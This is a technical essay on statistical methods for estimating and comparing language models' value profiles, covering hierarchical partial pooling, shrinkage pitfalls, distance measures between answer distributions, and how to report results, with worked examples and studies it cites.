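Here Δ_iv is how much more option 1 favours value v than option 2 does in case i. The weight w_v is the average for the respondent's group (models or physicians), u_mv is the respondent's departure from that average, and a_i is an effect of the case that all respondents share. The fit estimates how widely the departures vary for each value and pulls them towards zero, more strongly where they vary less. A joint Bradley–Terry fit needs the same kind of pooling for its δ terms.

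Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into percentages that add up to 100. Partial pooling barely changed the models' profiles. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, averaged 0.0091 between a model's separate and partially pooled profiles, compared with 0.0998 between the profiles of two different models. Partial pooling changed the physicians' profiles more, by 0.0241.

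The models' profiles are stable partly because of how the equation counts their answers. Most models gave at least nine identical answers out of ten in most cases, so ten answers carry little more information than one. But the equation has no model-by-case interaction and treats the ten as separate evidence, which makes s² too small and λ too large for the models. With one answer per case, their profiles would probably have moved about as much as the physicians' did. Chandak and colleagues note that pooling also draws the physicians closer together, which is probably why the joint fit flags more models as unlike them. That fit gives four models a probability above 0.97 of being further from the physicians' average than 95% of physicians are, and four others a probability above 0.85.

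The study also shows that merging votes differs from averaging people. When the researchers merged the physicians' votes and fitted one profile, autonomy received 43.7% and justice 12.9%. The average physician in the hierarchical fit gave them 55.8% and 5.0%. At least part of the reason is that physicians who disagree push the merged votes towards an even split, which flattens the profile. The same effect made the merged strengths in Tim's data smaller than the averaged ones.

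A pooled profile would describe the 12 models badly. Beneficence averages about 40% across them, but ranges from 15.8% for DeepSeek to 67.6% for GPT-5.2. Nonmaleficence is 52.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 32% for every other model. These percentages depend heavily on the annotations. When other physicians re-annotated the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The ranking of the models by distance from the physicians changed less.

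### When an outlier is real

The shrinkage formula moves each model's estimate toward the group average by the same fraction of its distance from that average, so the furthest estimates move the most. This is an improvement if they are far from the average by chance. But if a developer trained its model to be unusually blunt, partial pooling makes the model look less blunt than it is. The method lowers the average error across all the models but can raise the error for an individual model.

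A remedy is to replace the bell curve with a distribution that has heavier tails, such as Student's t, which gives more probability to values far from the group mean. Suppose the group mean is still 0.60, τ is 0.10 and the sampling error is 0.089, and the t distribution has the same scale and four degrees of freedom. For a model observed at 0.80, the most probable value is 0.71 under both distributions. For a model observed at 0.95, it is 0.79 under the bell curve and about 0.85 under the t distribution. A dozen models are too few to estimate how heavy the tails should be, so the analyst has to assume it and try more than one setting.

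Heavier tails do not help when the models fall into separate groups. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Anthropic's and Alibaba's models gave more than 99% of transcripts a political-risk score of exactly zero, while the other five gave nonzero scores to between 12% and 42% of them. No curve with a single peak describes all seven models. The researchers dropped the two models from their analysis of political risk, which is sensible when models are used as measuring instruments, but the zeros would be the main finding for someone studying the models themselves.

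A hospital that needs to know about one model can usually reduce noise better by adding more items than by partial pooling. Partial pooling is a substitute for data that the analyst cannot collect, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model.

### Models from the same family

The formula also assumes that models are independent draws from the group. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so five Claude models tell us less about language models in general than five models from different companies would. The cost is easy to work out for the panel that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used, with five Claude models, five from OpenAI, one Gemini and one Grok. Suppose τ² is 0.01 and half of it lies between families. The variance of the panel's average is then

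0.005 × (5² + 5² + 1² + 1²)/12² + 0.005/12 = 0.0022

The average of twelve independent models would have a variance of 0.01/12 = 0.0008. The panel's average is about as precise as that of 4.5 independent models, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points instead of 2.9.

A family term corrects this and also gives each model's estimate a better value to shrink towards. Suppose a new Claude model scores 0.80 on 20 items, and its family's average, estimated from plenty of data, is 0.78. With a variance of 0.005 within the family, λ is 0.38 and the estimate is 0.79. Without the family term, the formula would have pulled the estimate down to 0.71, towards the scores of models unlike this one.

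How much information to share between models depends on how alike they are. Dardeno, Worden and colleagues (2023), in *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions*, shared vibration data among four nominally identical helicopter blades, so that data from two blades with plenty of measurements informed the estimates for two with few. They contrast such groups with very different structures, such as suspension bridges of different designs, whose data may need extensive processing before sharing. Two snapshots of one model may be like the blades, but Claude and Grok are probably closer to the bridges. Even models from the same family can differ, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did on the questionnaires of Plisiecki and colleagues. When a developer has only one model in the panel, the data cannot separate f from g for that developer.

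Family terms also don't capture similarities between models from different developers. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked models from two vendors to guess regression coefficients. In two of its tests, the guesses correlated at 0.985 and 0.991 between vendors, about as highly as repeated guesses from one model. The paper concludes that the second vendor's guesses were not independent evidence in those tests. If all the models in a panel share a habit that distorts their answers, such as claiming to be caring, a hierarchical fit will include the distortion in its estimate of the group mean and show little uncertainty about it.

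### Estimating the spread from a dozen models

The amount of pooling depends on τ, and a small panel estimates τ poorly. Suppose the true shares of 12 models have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the models are random draws from a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.07 to 0.17. For the model with 20 items, λ could then range from 0.39 to 0.78, and the estimate from 0.68 to 0.76. With 200 items, the estimate stays between 0.77 and 0.79. Uncertainty about τ therefore matters most when a model has few items, which is also when pooling can help most. In a real panel, τ is even less certain because the analyst sees noisy shares instead of true ones.

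Estimates of τ can also collapse to zero, which silently turns partial pooling into complete pooling. Nicenboim and Vasishth reanalysed a reading-time experiment with 37 people and 15 items. A standard fit estimated the variation between items in the effect of sentence type at 0.0002, which is practically zero. A Bayesian fit with mild assumptions about plausible values gave 0.0475. Either figure could be wrong, but the second allows the effect to differ between items. However, the prior assumptions then have more influence on the estimates. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that with seven models, their prior aggressively shrinks the estimates of each model's sensitivity to word splitting.

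Only more models, preferably from more developers, can make the estimate of τ precise. Running the same models more often does not help. When *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) treated repeated runs of one model as a group of participants, the variance between participants was near zero for every model tested. In the hierarchical pool of *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, the variance of the average over M models never falls below the variance between models divided by M, however many times each model answers. Until more models are available, an analyst can rerun the fit with τ fixed at each end of its interval and see whether any conclusion changes.

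Showing the separate estimates beside the partially pooled ones guards against all of these errors, because readers can see how far pooling has moved each model's estimate. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) did this for seven models in a test of whether instructions to reason make answers worse when the probabilities are unknown. The hierarchical fit showed a large penalty across the panel. In the separate fits, the two weakest models did not show the penalty, and the estimate for one of them, phi3.5, was in the opposite direction.

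## Measuring and reporting the differences between models

After estimating each model's values separately, the analyst has to measure how far apart the models are. This is easy when there are only two values to choose between, because the share of responses favoring one of them describes a model's whole distribution. With a rating scale or a long list of values, two distributions can differ in several ways, and the common measures do not all detect the same differences.

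### Three measures on a five-point scale

Suppose three models each rate the same statement many times on a scale from 1 to 5. Model A always answers 3, model B answers 1 and 5 equally often, and model C always answers 4.

The *difference in means* shows which model gives higher answers on average. A and B never give the same answer, but both average 3, so their difference in means is zero.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two distributions P and Q with their equal mixture M:

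JS(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. For A and B, H(M) is 1.5, H(A) is 0 and H(B) is 1, so the divergence is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The divergence measures how much information one answer gives about which of the two models produced it. It is at its maximum here because only A answers 3 and only B answers 1 or 5.

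The divergence between A and C is also 1, and it would still be 1 if C always answered 5, because the formula ignores the order of the answers. *Wasserstein distance* takes the order into account. It measures how far, on average, one model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the other's:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(k) − F_Q(k)|, for k from 1 to 4

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. All of B's answers are two points from A's, so the distance between A and B is 2. C's answers are all one point from A's, so the distance between A and C is 1.

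| Pair | Difference in means | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the difference in means, and the two are equal when all the movement is in one direction. Reporting both therefore helps distinguish a shift from a change in spread. A and C differ only by a shift, while A and B differ only in spread.

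The distance assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It also depends on the length of the scale, so *ChronoCulture* (2026) divides it by the longest possible distance, which here gives 0.5 for A and B and 0.25 for A and C. The distance has no clear meaning for answers with no order, such as a choice among honesty, kindness and freedom. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) therefore distinguishes graded answers, which suit Wasserstein distance, from unordered ones, which need a Jensen–Shannon measure. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports an equal average of the two kinds of measure. That would give about 0.75 for A and B and 0.63 for A and C, but it is hard to say what this average measures.

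Both distances also exaggerate small differences when there are few answers, because noise can push them up but never below zero. If two identical models each answer an item 20 times, with a 50% chance of choosing honesty each time, their observed shares of honesty choices will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Averaging the distance over many items does not remove this error. The analyst can estimate it by calculating the same distance between two runs of one model.

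### Preference distributions from different model sizes

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) used Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They described a persona, such as a traveller of a given age and education, and asked for the probability that this person would choose each of 300 airports. They ran similar tests with restaurants and products. The tests concerned the personas' preferences, not the models' own values.

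Averaged over 20 personas, the three sizes of Llama differed by 0.36 to 0.50, which is 52% to 72% of the largest possible divergence (0.69 with natural logarithms). The models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 30% of personas. Changing the persona's age shifted the distribution by 0.33, and changing the education shifted it by 0.26. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt, but note that the difference between the two larger models is not clearly bigger than the largest prompt effects.

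Part of the divergence is probably noise. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, differed from itself by 0.48 between runs, about as much as it differed from the 70-billion model (0.47). The difference between the two larger models is more convincing, at 0.36, because each differed from itself by only 0.15 to 0.17 between runs. For a single scenario, a traveller leaving Indianapolis, the divergences between Llama sizes were 0.17 to 0.33, similar to those within the other two families.

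The method of asking matters even more. When the researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter model 300 times to name one destination, it answered Chicago O'Hare every time. When they asked it for probabilities, a single reply typically covered about 35 airports. The study's questions were about imaginary customers, and a study of values could find larger or smaller differences between models. The study's advice to name the model that produced each distribution applies in both cases.

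### Reducing twenty answers to one

Many studies avoid comparing distributions by keeping one answer per question from each model. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined whose values ten commercial models match. They asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey, with 20 prompts per question, and kept its most common answer to each question. They then scored each model by how close its answers were to those of 50,116 people in 30 countries, with 1 meaning identical answers.

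Keeping only the majority answer hides how consistently a model answers. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%, and about a quarter of its answers differed from its majority answer. The majority answer can also be due to chance. If model B answers 1 eleven times and 5 nine times, the analyst records a 1. If its true chance of answering 1 is 55%, a second set of 20 answers would have a majority of 5s about a quarter of the time.

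In an appendix, Wightman and colleagues measured this instability by drawing new sets of 20 from each model's recorded answers 200 times. Of the 45 items that every model had answered, DeepSeek V4's majority answer changed at least once on 23, and Claude Opus 4.6's on four (some of the 47 questions had several versions). The 95% intervals for the models' scores became between 7 and 60 times as wide.

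| Model | Score with fixed answers | Score with redrawn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 (0.745–0.746) | 0.749 (0.742–0.757) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 (0.610–0.611) | 0.609 (0.590–0.625) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 (0.608–0.609) | 0.621 (0.594–0.650) |

DeepSeek V3 is ahead of V4 when the answers are fixed, and their intervals do not overlap. When the answers are redrawn, V4 is ahead and the intervals mostly overlap. The first intervals are so narrow because they reflect only the sampling of 50,000 people. Wightman and colleagues conclude that a model's exact score means little, but that their main finding, the differences between social groups, still holds. Even the wider intervals from redrawn answers would probably be too narrow for a claim about other questions.

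The scoring rule also favours middling answers. If people are spread evenly over five answers, a model that always answers 3 is on average 1.2 points from a person's answer. A model that reproduces the people's distribution exactly is on average 1.6 points away, because its answer is often far from a given person's. Wasserstein distance reverses this result, giving 1.2 for the first model and 0 for the second. Wightman and colleagues say that Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 tend towards the midpoint (Opus 4.6 instead of 4.7 in an appendix), and these three models have the highest scores. They checked that a model which always chose the midpoint would not reproduce their main pattern of group differences, but Opus 4.7's score of 0.745 is still weak evidence that it shares the values of Europeans.

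### Comparing models with average human answers

Averaging the human answers causes a similar error. If half of a population answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3, even though nobody gave that answer, and model A matches the average perfectly.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested how much such choices matter, using 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The four models were small and are now old, so the errors are of more interest than the models' scores. One measure was the squared difference from the average human answer, and the other was Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions and is the basis of Jensen–Shannon divergence. The two measures correlated at only 0.47 (0.72 by rank). When Llama 3 gave scores without explanation, sampling its answers instead of always taking the most likely token reduced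 its squared difference from the American averages (0.098 to 0.073) but increased its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the American distributions (1.71 to 2.99).

Taking only the most likely tokens also reduces a distribution to one answer, and it can change the conclusion. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning first, its squared difference from Americans was 0.022 with sampled answers and 0.188 without sampling. The squared difference was 0.009 between the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. With sampling, then, the model looked roughly as close to Americans as some Western countries are to one another, while without sampling it looked much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

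Two models can have the same distribution of answers on every question and still differ in which answers go together. For example, both might choose honesty half the time on each of two items, but one chooses it on both items or on neither, while the other decides each item independently. Libovický detects such differences by running the whole questionnaire in one conversation and correlating the answers across runs. Mistral's sampled answers were the closest to the American averages, but their correlation pattern was 1.62 units from the American one, while no two human populations had patterns more than 0.95 apart. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar conflict between measures when they adapted a model to speak for particular social groups. Extra training brought it closer to people on individual questions, but a prompt describing the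 group did slightly better on the correlations.

Libovický needed about 100 samples for a stable squared difference and several hundred for a stable divergence. This is consistent with Miller's advice to add items rather than repeats, because that advice applies to an average over a panel, and estimating the distribution for a single item takes many repeats of that item.

### What a readable report contains

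A report should give **every model's distribution**, item by item, because readers can then calculate whichever distance or pooled figure suits their question.

A pooled summary is still useful to someone who wants one number, provided that it is reported with its weights and the spread between models. The choice of weights can change the result by several points. The standard deviation of the models' averages doesn't always capture the spread. For models A, B and C it is 0.47 points, but A and B have the same average, so the difference between their answers adds nothing to it. The average Wasserstein distance between pairs of models, which does include that difference, is 1.67. A pooled pattern can also hide differences between models. Wightman and colleagues found that answers averaged over ten real models matched the youngest and oldest people worst, but this pattern came from combining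 models whose patterns diverged. How well a model matched young or old people depended mainly on which model it was.

**Intervals for ranks** keep readers from taking middle places in a ranking too seriously, since these are often unstable. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds them by testing every pair of models. If four of 20 models score significantly higher than a given model and six score significantly lower, its interval runs from 5 to 14. The result depends on the unit of analysis. On MMLU, the ranks of 15 models looked clearly distinct when the researchers treated every answer as independent. When they treated each of the 57 subjects as one observation, many intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The report should also state whether the 95% confidence applies to each model's interval separately or to all of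 them at once. Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest ignoring differences smaller than a set margin, such as two percentage points.

These tests need **a correction for many comparisons**. Twenty models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so if all the models were identical, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten significant differences on average. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The correction should cover every comparison the analyst made, including unreported ones. In an example from *evalci* with nine models, and so 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction, even with 14,042 questions. For a panel of 225 value items, Holm's strictest threshold raises the smallest difference that the test can reliably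 detect from about 9 percentage points to about 14.

**Reporting the model snapshot and the test date** lets others repeat the test and tell whether a later result differs because the model changed. Wightman and colleagues list dated versions for some models, such as GPT-5.5 of 23 April 2026, but they also list "mistral-large-latest", a label that can later refer to a different model.

A report should describe **the mix of items** alongside any average, because the mix can change the conclusion as well as the size of the average. On the full set of questions that Wightman and colleagues used, a person's country generally explained at least as much of the variation in alignment as 15 social characteristics did together. On the 21 questions based on Schwartz's values, country explained much less for most models.

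**Refusals** need to be reported separately for each model because they determine which questions the comparison covers. In the same study, they ranged from 0.8% of answers for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers dropped eight items that at least one model had always refused, which lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 but left Opus 4.7's almost unchanged. The gap between the two models therefore grew from 0.139 to 0.164, even though neither model's answers had changed.
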